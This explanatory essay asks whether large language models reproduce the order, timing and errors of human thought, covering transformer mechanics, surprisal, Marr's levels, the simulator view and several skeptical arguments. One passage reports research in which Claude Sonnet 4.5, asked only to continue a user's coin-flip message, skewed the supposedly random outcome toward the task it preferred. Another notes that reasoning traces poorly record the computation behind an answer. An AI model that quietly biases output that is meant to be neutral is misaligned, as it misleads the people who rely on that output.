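# Can Large Language Models Reproduce the Dynamics of Human Thought?

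## What the claim means and how a language model computes step by step

A large language model, such as those in OpenAI's GPT series, is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one word or piece of a word at a time. These models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and their output often resembles what a person would have written. Researchers in psychology, linguistics and neuroscience disagree about how far the resemblance goes. It might be limited to the finished text, or a large enough model might also approximate how human thought unfolds from moment to moment, including its hesitations and changes of mind.

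Suppose you ask a person and a language model for the capital of Australia. The person pauses for a second, begins to say "Syd–", then stops and says "Canberra". The model prints "Canberra". Their answers are the same, but the person hesitated and corrected a mistake first. That mistake will probably also make them warier if the next question is about Turkey, where the largest city isn't the capital either. The dynamics of behaviour are its order, its timing and its dependence on what came before. A claim that a model reproduces human dynamics is about these features as well as the final answer.

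### Three strengths of the claim

The weakest version of the claim is output match, which means that the model gives the same responses as people, about as often as people give them. If three people in ten answer "Sydney" to a question, a model with a perfect output match also answers "Sydney" about three times in ten.

A process match requires the same steps in the same order, with the same relative effort, however many seconds they take. Some part of the model's computation would have to favour Sydney before it favoured Canberra, and the question about Australia would have to take more work than the same question about France, where the first city that comes to mind is the right one. A timing match also requires the time in seconds to be about the same. A voice assistant with a timing match would start to speak after about as long as a person does, and would break off and correct itself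 at about the same moment.

A model can be human-level without being human-like. A model that answers "Canberra" every time is human-level on the question because it does as well as people, and better than many of them. It is not human-like, because it lacks people's pattern of slips and delays. Making it more human-like would lower its score. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, place the scientific value of these models in reproducing characteristic patterns of human cognition, not in outperforming people.

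There is an older dispute about whether process match is enough or whether a theory of thought must also account for real time. *The Place of Time in Cognition* (2020) examines the case made by the "dynamicists", who model the mind as a system changing continuously under differential equations. They argue that cognitive processes always unfold in real time, so a theory built from discrete steps must leave something out. The paper replies that neurotransmitters can diffuse and muscle fibres can contract within a fraction of a second without any change in what the person is thinking. It adds that if the same process can run in neurons or in silicon, its speed depends on the material. On this view, a model could have a full process match while running a thousand times faster than a person. That seems right for mental division, the paper's own example, but less so for conversation, where a reply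 that comes two seconds late can mean something different from a prompt one.

### One forward pass

A GPT-type model is a transformer, the standard neural-network design for language models. It splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that also encodes the token's position. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, usually 12 to 96 or more (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025).

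Each layer does two main things to each vector. An operation called attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a small network then transforms the result. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate attention with the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired". At the word "it", a reader can't yet know whether the chicken or the road is meant, and the model's vector for "it" draws heavily on both. In simplified form the operation is a weighted sum,

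aᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ xⱼ, over every position j up to and including i,

where xⱼ is the vector at position j and the weight αᵢⱼ grows with the similarity between the vectors at i and j. In the full version the model derives three further vectors from each token: a query, which it compares with the keys of the earlier tokens to set the weights, and a value, which enters the sum. The sum never reaches forward, so the vector for a token can depend on what precedes it and on nothing that follows.

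After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. For the question about Australia, the model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.97 and "Sydney" 0.02. A complete run from input to probabilities is called a forward pass.

### From probabilities to text

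A language model generates text one token at a time. In an example from Stanford lecture slides (2025), the model is given the phrase "So long and thanks for all" and computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, and the software then chooses one, here "the". Often the software draws the token at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling. The same question can then get different answers on different runs, so a researcher can compare the spread of the model's answers with the spread in a crowd of people. The software adds the chosen token to the input and runs another forward pass, and the loop continues until the model produces a special token that marks the end.

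The model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them at every step. *BUDDY* (2026) describes how each step compares the new token's query with all the cached keys and adds the new token's own key and value to the cache. The cache is the closest thing the basic model has to a memory of the exchange so far, although the model could recompute everything in it from the text.

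A person hears a question word by word, whereas the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and then generates its answer one token at a time. Processing the prompt in parallel still gives the same probabilities at each word as processing it from left to right, because attention at each token uses only that token and earlier ones. A single pass over a sentence therefore yields a prediction for every word in it.

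Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before they answer, work the same way. They produce a reasoning trace, a stretch of tokens that goes back into the input so that the eventual answer can depend on it. Each token stays in the input once the model has produced it, so the model can correct a mistake only by writing more. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) warn in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* that such traces are at best a partial and unreliable record of the computation behind the answer. A trace that contains "Sydney is the largest city, but the capital is Canberra" is therefore not reliable evidence that the model made the same false start as the person. Some traces can also contain phrases like "wait, no" simply because the model learned from text in which people often write them.

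### What stands in for time

Each step in this computation has a layer and a position in the text, but no set duration in seconds. The same model on a faster chip computes essentially the same probabilities sooner.

*On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) divides the time a user waits for an answer into scheduling, processing the prompt and generating the tokens. According to *Accelerating Cross-Model LLM Inference via Attention Map Reuse* (2026), computing power typically limits how fast a system can process a prompt, while the speed of generation depends mostly on how quickly the hardware can load the model's weights and cache from memory. A longer prompt takes longer to process, so the wait is partly related to the computation. But the time each step takes depends on the machine and how many other people are using it, so a two-second pause from a chatbot may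 just mean that the server is busy.

Anyone who wants to compare a model with human timing therefore needs something else to count. The oldest candidate is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | the words before it).

A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand has about 10 bits. In theory, words with higher surprisal should take longer to read.

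Researchers can also use depth as the time axis, treating the layers of a single forward pass as successive moments. *Exploring Similarity between Neural and LLM Trajectories in Language Processing* (2025) follows what it calls a latent trajectory through the layers and compares it with the course of brain activity during reading. The natural pairing, which *Linguistics and Human Brain* (2026) also discusses, matches shallow layers with early brain responses and deep layers with late ones. For a decision, researchers can look for the layer at which the eventual answer overtakes the alternatives. For example, Sydney might lead at layer 20 and Canberra from layer 30 on.

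For reasoning models, we can also measure the length of the reasoning trace. If a harder problem takes the model more reasoning tokens and a person more seconds, the token count can stand in for response time, which is how long a person takes to answer after being given a task.

Surprisal, depth and trace length measure different things. Surprisal is calculated for a word the model received, depth describes what happens within one forward pass, and trace length is a total over many passes. A model could therefore slow down as humans do by one measure but not by another.

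A linking hypothesis is an assumption that ties a quantity in the model to a human measure, such as "reading time rises with surprisal" or "response time rises with the number of reasoning tokens". Shah and colleagues point out that a good fit under one linking hypothesis may weaken or disappear under another, so a reported match always depends on the assumption as well as the model. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) argues that a linking hypothesis should also connect behaviour to hypotheses about the hidden mechanism in a way that people can interpret. It argues that surprisal from a language model fails this test as long as nobody understands what the model's internal transformations encode. This is a fair criticism of surprisal as an explanation, but surprisal can still predict reading times, which is all that some researchers want from it.

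### Same answer, same procedure

Two older distinctions from cognitive science help clarify what a match of either kind would establish. One comes from David Marr (1982), who studied vision and argued that any information-processing system needs explaining at three levels. He used a supermarket cash register as an example. At the computational level, the register does addition, which is the right operation because the order of the goods shouldn't affect the bill and a refund should cancel a purchase. At the algorithmic level, it follows a procedure, usually adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. At the implementation level, it consists of wires and transistors. A child adding on paper may follow the same procedure with completely different hardware.

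The levels constrain each other only loosely. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) gives the example of choosing the option with the highest expected value. A person could calculate every expected value in full, go by the payoff of the most likely outcome, or imagine a few outcomes and average them. In many cases, all three methods would lead to the same choice.

So even a very good output match is evidence about the computational level. A claim of process match concerns the algorithm, and a claim of timing match also concerns the hardware. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), which defends the use of language models in linguistics, discusses this point, raised by its critics, and attributes the remaining disagreement partly to how confidently each side expects models and people to converge. Errors can help distinguish algorithms. Marr observed that different algorithms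 tend to fail in radically different ways when pushed to their limits, which is one reason to check whether a model wrongly answers "Sydney" when people do.

Zenon Pylyshyn draws the other distinction, between weak and strong equivalence. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They are strongly equivalent if they also use the same procedure, built from the same basic operations. In *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, Buller explains that using the same procedure requires each intermediate state of one system to have exactly one counterpart in the other, with the counterparts occurring in the same order. Buller discusses two programs that are identical except that one finishes by adding n and the other by adding 2n and then subtracting n. Their outputs never differ, so no set of inputs and outputs could distinguish them.

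Pylyshyn thought that response times could often do it, if read correctly. *Constraining Functional Architecture*, a chapter of his 1984 book *Computation and Cognition*, treats response time as an index of how many basic steps a process took. It rejects reading response time as the duration of a type of thought, because the same computation can take different times on different machines, or on one machine on different days, for instance because a disk arm has farther to travel. It also rejects treating response time as one more response for the model to produce. A program that printed "Canberra, 1.4 seconds" might fit the data perfectly without explaining how people arrive at that answer.

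The comparison therefore concerns how response times change with the task, not absolute speed. In a memory task that Buller describes, a person memorises a short list of digits and then decides whether a 7 was on it. If the mental search stops when it reaches the 7, the response should take longer the further down the list the 7 is. If the search always runs to the end, the position of the 7 should make no difference, though a longer list would still take longer. Pylyshyn calls procedures "complexity equivalent" when their resource use varies with the input in the same way, and the chapter treats this as necessary but not sufficient for strong equivalence. Process match, which involves relative resource use, is close to this middle standard.

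Richardson and colleagues think full strong equivalence is the wrong standard for comparing a transformer with a brain. They call it "hard" equivalence and use "strong" for a looser match on features of the activity, such as trial and revision, so "strong equivalence" can mean different things in different papers.

Pylyshyn conceded that inferring steps from the time a person takes requires assuming that more steps take more time, which could be false in a given case. The remedy was to look for agreement with other methods. Comparing a person with a language model also requires assuming that surprisal, depth or token count tracks the steps the model takes. If the person's times don't match the model's measurements, either assumption may be false, or the claim itself may be.

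## Whether predicting human text requires reproducing human thought

The main theoretical argument for the claim is based on pre-training, the first phase of a model's training. The model assigns probabilities to the next token of a document, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the actual next token. What people write depends on what they think, so, according to this argument, a model that keeps getting better at predicting their writing must eventually capture the thinking behind it.

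*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. A model that can predict the criminal's name just before a murder mystery reveals it must have worked out from the evidence who did it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) makes the same point with more ordinary text. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, a model needs some procedure for long multiplication. To continue a story about a woman who asks an ex-colleague to recommend her for a job, unaware that he also wants it, the model needs some representation of what each of them wants and knows.

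Predicting human text well takes more than word association. But a model that predicts the answer to a written multiplication problem needn't use the same procedure as the writer. To conclude that prediction requires reproducing human thought, one must also show that capturing what thinking produces requires capturing how it unfolds, and most of the disagreement is about that step.

### GPT as a simulator

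One version of the argument, which AI alignment researchers have debated since 2022, describes GPT as a simulator. On this view, the trained network gives probabilities for the next token based on the text so far, just as a law of physics gives the next state of the world based on the current one. Sampling a token and adding it to the text moves the simulated world forward by one step. A quiz contestant in the text who says "Syd– no, Canberra" is a pattern that evolves under the law, like a planet in orbit. This explains why the same network can continue an expert's essay and a confused forum post equally convincingly.

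Defenders of the simulator view say that the simulation is the text changing token by token, and that the view makes almost no claim about what happens inside a forward pass. They mostly reject the stronger reading that the word "simulator" invites, in which the network contains a working model of the writer's mind and runs it forward to predict what the writer would say. Critics reply that almost any system with a changing state would then count as a simulator, including AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go. But a model trained on prediction can at least try to continue a grandmaster's game in that player's style from the first twenty moves, which AlphaZero can't do because it learned to win.

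One defender of the simulator view has drawn a comparison with weather forecasting. A conventional forecasting model divides the atmosphere into cells and calculates the physics of each. GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind, skips those calculations and forecasts with far less computation, using patterns it learned from past weather. If language models are like GraphCast, the simulator view gives reason to think that their output matches human output, but no reason to think that the
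 process behind it does.

Critics also give reasons to doubt that the network runs an internal copy of the writer. Suppose a web page lists a cryptographic hash (a scrambled code computed from a password), followed by the password itself. The writer started with the password and easily computed the hash. A model predicting the page sees the hash first and has to recover the password, so copying the writer's process wouldn't help. Even successful imitation can involve thinking that the person being imitated never did. An actor playing a Roman senator, for example, thinks about the historical period and which scenes will be hard to perform.

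### Predicting a mind and being one

The murder mystery has the same asymmetry. Finzi and colleagues point out that the author may have chosen the murderer first and invented the evidence afterwards, so only the predictor has to solve the crime.

They tested this gap with artificial data. In one experiment, a short program took a random string of 32 bits, applied a simple rule to it four times, and hid some of the original bits. A language model had to predict the result from the remaining bits. The computing power needed to train the model grew exponentially with the number of hidden bits, as it would if the model were trying every possible combination. In another experiment, the program generated sequences from a table of probabilities and hid part of the table. The model learned to estimate the missing probabilities from the sequence as it went along, a strategy the program never used.

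*Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes* (Ruebeck, James and colleagues, 2017) shows that predicting a string can take more memory than generating it, even when the string contains only zeros and ones. In one example, each symbol has a 55% chance of repeating the one before it. The best predictor must always remember the last symbol, which takes one bit of memory. A generator of the same string can spend 90% of its time in a state where it flips a fair coin, and its average memory is only about 0.57 bits by the paper's formula.

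A widely read argument from 2023 applied this asymmetry to GPT. A person making up nonsense words can choose any they like, but the model has to predict the ones they chose. The model also has to predict people's mistakes, and it has only one forward pass per token to predict a verse that someone may have spent an hour writing. The argument concludes that nothing in the training objective limits a model to human ability, and that a system trained on such a different task would be unlikely to think as people do.

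The conclusion about ability is sound, but the one about thinking is weaker, and several replies dispute the reasoning behind it. Brains also predict their sensory input, and that task has no upper limit of difficulty either. We also can't infer much about what a finite network learns from what its training objective would reward in the limit. People would benefit from predicting lottery numbers, for example, but they don't learn to do it.

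For a model with limited resources, the most efficient way to predict a systematic human mistake may be to reproduce the process that causes it. For example, people may name Sydney as Australia's capital because the most famous city comes to mind first. If so, a network in which famous cities also gain an early lead would predict the mistake with little computation. Reproducing the causes of random slips would mostly take more computation than the better predictions justify. So a model that predicts human text may reproduce some of the processes behind it, even though prediction alone doesn't show that it does. We have to look inside the model to find out.

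### What a predictor keeps track of

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked inside small transformers. They generated training data from a source that moves between hidden states and emits a token at each move. Even an observer who knows the source's rules perfectly can't see which state it is in. The best the observer can do is to keep a probability for each hidden state, called a belief state, and update it after every token:

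η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

Here η is the list of probabilities before token x, and T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table that gives, for each state, the chance of emitting x and moving to each possible next state. The denominator, in which **1** is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities add up to one.

For a source with three hidden states, the theory predicts that the possible belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. Shai and colleagues recovered this fractal from the transformer's internal vectors with a linear regression. It emerged gradually during training and disappeared when they shuffled which belief state went with which input. In a second source, many different belief states led to the same next-token probabilities. The distances between the transformer's internal vectors still correlated much more strongly with the distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) than with the distances between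 next-token predictions (R² = 0.31).

This suggests that a good predictor of people has the internal dynamics of an observer. A contestant about to answer may have only Sydney in mind, while the predictor assigns something like 30% probability to Sydney and 70% to Canberra, and updates these probabilities with each word. This is more like listening than speaking. The argument from prediction may therefore be stronger for reading and listening than for speaking and deciding, although models that predict text better don't always fit human reading times better.

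However, *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that a next-token predictor doesn't have to form a complete belief state at the point where it computes its output. In Shai and colleagues' second source, the full pattern was indeed missing from the final layer and appeared only when they combined all the layers. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) notes that researchers have found the same geometry in recurrent networks, which process text differently from transformers. Finding the right belief states in a network therefore doesn't show which steps it took to reach them.

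### Shared mistakes

Models often make mistakes that look human. These mistakes may not show that models and people share a process, because two systems of similar ability will often fail on the same hard items, whatever their methods.

This need not conflict with Marr's observation that different algorithms fail in different ways, because comparing failures works best on a system that hasn't been shown them in advance. Language models have read a lot of text by people who were wrong, so a model can learn that people write "Sydney" without making the slip that leads them to write it. Shared mistakes are better evidence when the task is new to both people and the model. One proposal from the debate is to train people and a transformer on the same unfamiliar sequence and see whether they make the same errors.

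### How small errors add up

How good does prediction have to be before the model's text matches human text? Let P be the true distribution of human text and Q the model's distribution. Pre-training minimises the cross-entropy, which is the model's average surprisal on human text, and it splits into two parts:

H(P, Q) = H(P) + D(P‖Q).

H(P) is the entropy of human text, the unpredictability that no model can remove. D(P‖Q) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(P/Q) over human text. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. A model with the lowest possible loss would therefore produce text with the same distribution as human text. But nobody knows H(P) exactly, so a developer can't calculate the remaining divergence from the training loss.

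By the chain rule, the divergence for a whole text is the sum of the average divergences at each token:

D(P‖Q) = Σₜ E[D(P(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎) ‖ Q(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎))],

where xₜ is the token at position t, x₍<ₜ₎ is everything before it, and E is an average over human text. Suppose the model is off by only 0.001 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Over 1,000 tokens, the total is 1 nat. A result called Pinsker's inequality turns this into a limit on the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of texts:

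TV ≤ √(D/2).

| Error per token | Total over 1,000 tokens | Upper limit on TV | Best possible success rate for a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 nats | 1 nat | about 0.71 | about 85% |
| 0.0001 nats | 0.1 nats | about 0.22 | about 61% |

The last column is for a judge who sees one text, equally likely to be human or generated, and has to say which it is. The first row shows that a tiny error per token doesn't guarantee that the texts are hard to tell apart. It doesn't show that they are easy to tell apart, because the true distance could be much smaller than the limit. At 0.001 nats per token, the limit reaches 1 after 2,000 tokens and then guarantees nothing. This matters for free-running simulation, where a model continues from its own earlier output.

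A model's average error can also hide poor predictions of the behaviour at issue here. If written self-corrections begin at one token in 10,000, being off by one nat at every one of them adds only 0.0001 nats to the average. A model could therefore be badly wrong about when people change their minds with almost no effect on its overall score.

### What the text leaves out

Even a perfect score at predicting text would not show whether a model reproduces the timing of human thought. If one person types a message of condolence in two seconds, and another takes two minutes and deletes three drafts before sending the same message, they leave identical training data. Let x be the finished text and z everything about its production, including the pauses and deletions. Pre-training depends only on P(x), which is the sum of P(x, z) over all z. Any two populations of writers with the same P(x) would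 therefore produce the same model, even if their z differed greatly. Output can fail to identify its source even in very simple cases. Ruebeck and colleagues found binary sequences for which two differently built minimal generators produce exactly the same statistics.

The process does leave some traces in the text. Hurried writing tends to differ from careful writing, so a model could learn something about how a text was produced. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, treat web text as the compressed result of a longer thought process whose steps are usually missing from the data. They had GPT-4o-mini write out plausible missing thoughts for mathematical web pages, then trained a small model on the pages with these thoughts added. It scored 25.4% on a mathematics test, compared with 5.7% for a model trained on the raw pages and 19.4% for one trained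 on step-by-step paraphrases. So models can fill in useful reasoning that the writer left out. But this reasoning isn't necessarily what the writer thought, and the method doesn't recover how long the writer's thinking took.

Other kinds of data do record the process. *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (2026) describes how people composing text pause while planning, type in bursts of about a clause, and delete and retype as they revise. Copying a text mainly involves perception and movement, so the keystrokes differ even if the finished page is the same. *Can You See Me Think?* (2025) uses essays collected through an interface that saved a timestamped copy of the text when the writer pressed backspace. A model trained on enough logs like these could learn when people pause and what they delete. Speech transcripts that keep every "um"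 contain a little of the same information.

Even a keystroke log doesn't show the thinking directly. *IRIS* (2026), a tool for exploring a document's history, labels a long pause before a burst of typing as planning and a stretch with more than three deletions as reviewing. These rules of thumb are reasonable, but *Writing as a Self-Organized Critical Process* (2026) cautions that several processes can accompany a pause, and that a writer can review a passage without changing it. A model could therefore learn to predict pauses without learning what causes them.

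The argument from prediction makes a good case for output match on the kinds of text the model learned from, to the extent that the model's remaining error is small. Output match includes some dynamics, because the order of words and their dependence on earlier words are part of the text. The argument allows for a process match but does not require one. It gives no reason to expect a timing match unless the training data record time.

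### Training after prediction

All of this assumes a base model, which has had only pre-training and so only predicts text. Developers usually go on to train the model with reinforcement learning, which makes its high-scoring responses more likely. The score may reflect what people prefer or whether an answer is correct, but neither kind of score rewards the model for giving each answer as often as people do. If three in ten people say "Sydney", a base model minimises its loss by giving "Sydney" a probability of 0.3, while a model rewarded for correct answers scores highest by never saying it. Reinforcement learning can therefore weaken the output match that the argument supports. Similarly, rewarding the final answer does not specifically encourage reasoning traces that follow human steps.

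Marks and colleagues at Anthropic argue that much of the text predictor remains in the finished model. In their account, pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. When they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a programming notebook, much as a base model might.

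They also report evidence that later training changes more than the Assistant's replies. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a harmless probability problem and a request for help with poisoning a city's water. The model had to continue the user's message instead of replying to it. It made the coin land on the harmless task 88% of the time and on the harmful one 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, it consistently favoured the side of the coin assigned to the task it preferred. Predicting human text would not by itself produce this bias, and the base model typically gave each side about 50%.

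Marks and colleagues expect that much heavier reinforcement learning could make models less like their base versions. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter account of the same work, leaves open whether later training adds goals beyond producing plausible text. For now, a base model is a fairer test of the argument from prediction than a chatbot, because if a chatbot doesn't hesitate where people do, the cause could be its later training rather than a limit on what a model can learn from prediction.

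## Arguments that language models cannot reproduce human dynamics

The argument from prediction leaves open that a model could reproduce at least some of the steps of human thought, but several critics think they can rule this out in advance. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts their arguments by the limit the critics assert. They may hold that human-level language is impossible for any computer, possible but too slow, impossible to learn from a feasible amount of data, beyond this type of network, or not a matter of computation at all. Even if a critic is right about one of these limits, a language model could still approximate people in other ways.

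### The brain as a complex system

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate an argument from their 2022 book. They argue that the brain is a complex system, that no mathematical model we can build captures the behaviour of such systems, and that computers can only run mathematical models. They conclude that artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human cognitive abilities, is mathematically impossible.

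"Complex" has a technical meaning here. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, lists seven features of complex systems from the book. For example, the parts of a complex system can change their function, and a steady supply of energy keeps the system from settling down. The system is also chaotic, so a tiny difference at the start can grow into a large one, and non-ergodic, which means that we can't predict its path by averaging over the states it could be in. Smith (2023), in *ChatGPT*, gives the weather and the traffic of Istanbul as examples, and argues that a machine would have to predict people's behaviour very reliably to converse intelligently. But people hold conversations without predicting each other very reliably.

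Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, distinguishes two meanings of "cannot" in the book's argument. It could mean that we don't currently know how to model complex systems mathematically, or that no method of doing so could ever exist. The conclusion needs the second meaning, but the book mostly offers evidence for the first. It surveys existing methods and cites the physicists Feynman and Heisenberg, who doubted that mathematics could advance far enough. It has no proof about the brain comparable to Alan Turing's proof that a program able to tell whether any given program will eventually stop would lead to a contradiction.

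Rapaport also objects that a model needn't be perfect. A self-driving car, for example, only has to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers do. In their answer to critics, the book's two authors deny that they required perfection. They say that mathematics can describe only regularities, so it can't capture any complex system well enough for an engineer to build one, not even a parrot that solves a new foraging problem at the first attempt. When Rapaport asked what turbulence has to do with cognition, they pointed to the turbulent flow of blood in the brain. But turbulence has regularities too, and engineers can calculate a wing's average lift and drag well enough to build aircraft without predicting where each eddy behind the wing will form.

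A much simpler system shows what chaos does and doesn't rule out. The logistic map starts from a number between 0 and 1 and produces each new number from the last:

xₙ₊₁ = 4xₙ(1 − xₙ).

Suppose we know the starting value to within 10⁻¹⁰. The error roughly doubles at each step, so after 33 steps it has grown by a factor of 2³³, or about 8.6 billion, to 0.86. All the values lie between 0 and 1, so an error this large makes the forecast worthless. Measuring the starting value ten times more precisely would extend the forecast by only three or four steps.

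Yet mathematicians know the map's long-run behaviour exactly. From almost any starting value, the share of the time that the sequence spends below x is

(2/π) arcsin √x.

The map therefore spends about 20% of its time below 0.1, another 20% above 0.9, and only about 6% between 0.45 and 0.55. A second copy of the map with a different starting value has the same proportions and the same dynamics. In both copies, a value near 1 leads to a value near 0 and then a climb. For example, 0.99 leads to 0.04, 0.15 and 0.52. The second copy can't predict where the first will be at step 50, but it accurately shows how such a sequence behaves.

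Simon points out that we may be unable to predict exactly where and when a particular hurricane will reach land, but we can still build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, a machine could be a good model of people without copying any particular person. The claim that language models can reproduce human dynamics is about people in general. If the brain is chaotic, which Simon considers debatable, even a perfect duplicate of a person would soon diverge from the original, but it would be odd to call the duplicate unlike a human for that reason.

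Chaos also has little effect on one-step prediction, in which a model receives a person's real history before it predicts each new response. If we measure the logistic map afresh at every step, the error in the next value never exceeds about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. The errors become large only when the forecast continues from its own earlier output.

The logistic map is an easy case because its rule never changes, whereas people do change. Smith objects that each version of ChatGPT responds to a fixed world defined by its training data. A model trained on how people behaved in 2021 may be wrong about how they typically behave now, and one person's habits can shift during a single conversation. These changes are a good reason to expect errors, but not to think that approximation is impossible.

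Landgrebe and Smith accept that a program's output can resemble that of a complex system in some respects, and that ChatGPT's output does. They deny that this makes the program a complex system, but matching the output requires only the resemblance. They also dismiss models' rising benchmark scores, partly because test questions had leaked into the training data. Even without leaks, high scores would show only that a model performs at a human level, not that it is human-like.

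Their argument rules out, at most, predicting one person's exact course of thought far into the future. A model could still match the typical order, timing and errors of human thought.

### A proof about learning from data

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that human thought is a form of computation. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they try to prove formally that learning to imitate it would take an astronomical amount of time and data.

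They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many samples as she likes from a distribution D. Each sample pairs a situation s, described in at most n bits, with something a person did in that situation. From these samples, she must find a program of limited size that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n),

where A(s) is the program's response, B is the set of all possible behaviours and Bₛ is the set of behaviours that people might show in situation s. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is how often a random guess would succeed. The margin ε(n) can be very small, but it must not shrink faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. If people might show two of eight possible behaviours, a random guess succeeds 25% of the time. With n = 1,000 and d = 2, a program would pass if it succeeded 25.0001% of the time. Dr. Ingenia doesn't even have to find such a program every time she tries, as long as her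 chance of finding one is not negligible.

This is a far lower standard than an output match. A program that always answered "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia would meet it for that question, because some people give that answer. If learning even this much from human data were infeasible, learning to match how often people give each answer, the steps they take or their timing would be infeasible too.

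The proof relies on a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. We are given sample questions with their yes-or-no answers, and we must decide whether a short, efficient program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. A method that solved Dr. Ingenia's problem could also solve this one. We would run it on the samples several times, test the resulting programs on new samples, and see whether the best one beat chance. Since no efficient method can always tell the two cases apart, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that none can solve Dr. Ingenia's problem.

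Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identifies the mistake. The samples in Hirahara's problem can come from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. The proof therefore shows that no efficient method can learn all such distributions, but it never uses the fact that Dr. Ingenia's samples describe human behaviour. If we replace the situations with photographs from ImageNet, a standard image-recognition dataset, and the behaviours with their labels, the same reasoning would imply that learning to label the photographs is intractable, although computers have been able to do this for years. It would also imply that learning to tell bright images from dark ones is intractable.

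Some distributions are too hard to learn, such as one in which a cryptographic hash function generates the responses. But human behaviour has a lot of structure. Chess players' moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. A learner can succeed where a blind search would fail if its built-in tendencies, which computer scientists call inductive biases, suit the structure of the data. Children, for example, learn to behave like the people around them from a limited sample of behaviour, with the help of a brain that evolved for the purpose.

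One way to repair the proof would be to find a part of human behaviour as hard to learn as a hash function. For example, a person can encrypt a message with a secret random key, and no model could learn to predict the result without the key. Guerzhoy replies that this is neither a natural nor an interesting learning problem. A successful repair would need a precise definition of human-like behaviour and an argument that an interesting part of it is unlearnable. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable.

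Language models easily exceed the proof's low threshold for success on ordinary text. If ten of 50,000 possible tokens would be acceptable at some point in a sentence, a random guess would succeed once in 5,000 attempts, and current models do far better. van Rooij and colleagues expect models to fail in more complex situations, where they say a model will be "wrong in exponentially many situations". They may be right that stricter tests will expose large differences between models and people, but the proof gives no reason to expect this because it isn't about human data.

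The proof also depends on unproved assumptions such as P ≠ NP, which says that for some problems, checking a solution is easy but finding one is not. In his later paper, Guerzhoy argues that a physicalist should hesitate to rely on this. Evolution produced creatures that use language, so if producing them is intractable, either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This argument is weaker than his first because evolution didn't learn from samples of human behaviour, so the proof wouldn't apply to it directly. But his first objection is enough to show that the proof doesn't count against output match or any stronger claim.

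### A fixed number of layers

In 2020, soon after OpenAI released GPT-3, a widely discussed forum post argued that transformers might be limited in how long they could think. A person can keep looking at a picture until they find a camouflaged animal, but GPT-3 used the same 96 layers for every prediction. Commenters pointed out that GPT-3 sometimes answered a question correctly if the prompt led it to write out its reasoning first, which reasoning models now do routinely. The post's author had expressed very low confidence in it from the start, and by 2023 had added a warning not to assume that they still agreed with most of it. But a single forward pass does have a limit, which computer scientists have described precisely.

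William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a single forward pass of a "log-precision" transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. In these transformers, the number of bits in each internal number grows with the logarithm of the input's length. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays fixed as the input gets longer, although their width can grow. Each gate checks whether enough of its inputs are on. These circuits can still do a lot, including multiplying and sorting numbers.

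Transformers appear unable to keep track of a series of permutations. An example is the problem of finding a coin hidden under one of five cups after a list of moves that each rearrange the cups. David Barrington showed in the 1980s that this is among the hardest problems in NC¹, a class whose circuits use simpler gates than those in TC⁰ but whose depth can grow with the logarithm of the input's length. If TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the problem in one pass for lists of every length. Circuits in TC⁰ can solve it if there are only four cups.

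The argument about cups depends on TC⁰ being smaller than NC¹. Most complexity theorists expect this to be true, but nobody had proved it when Merrill and Sabharwal published their result. If the two classes turned out to be the same, the example would no longer show a limit on what a forward pass can compute.

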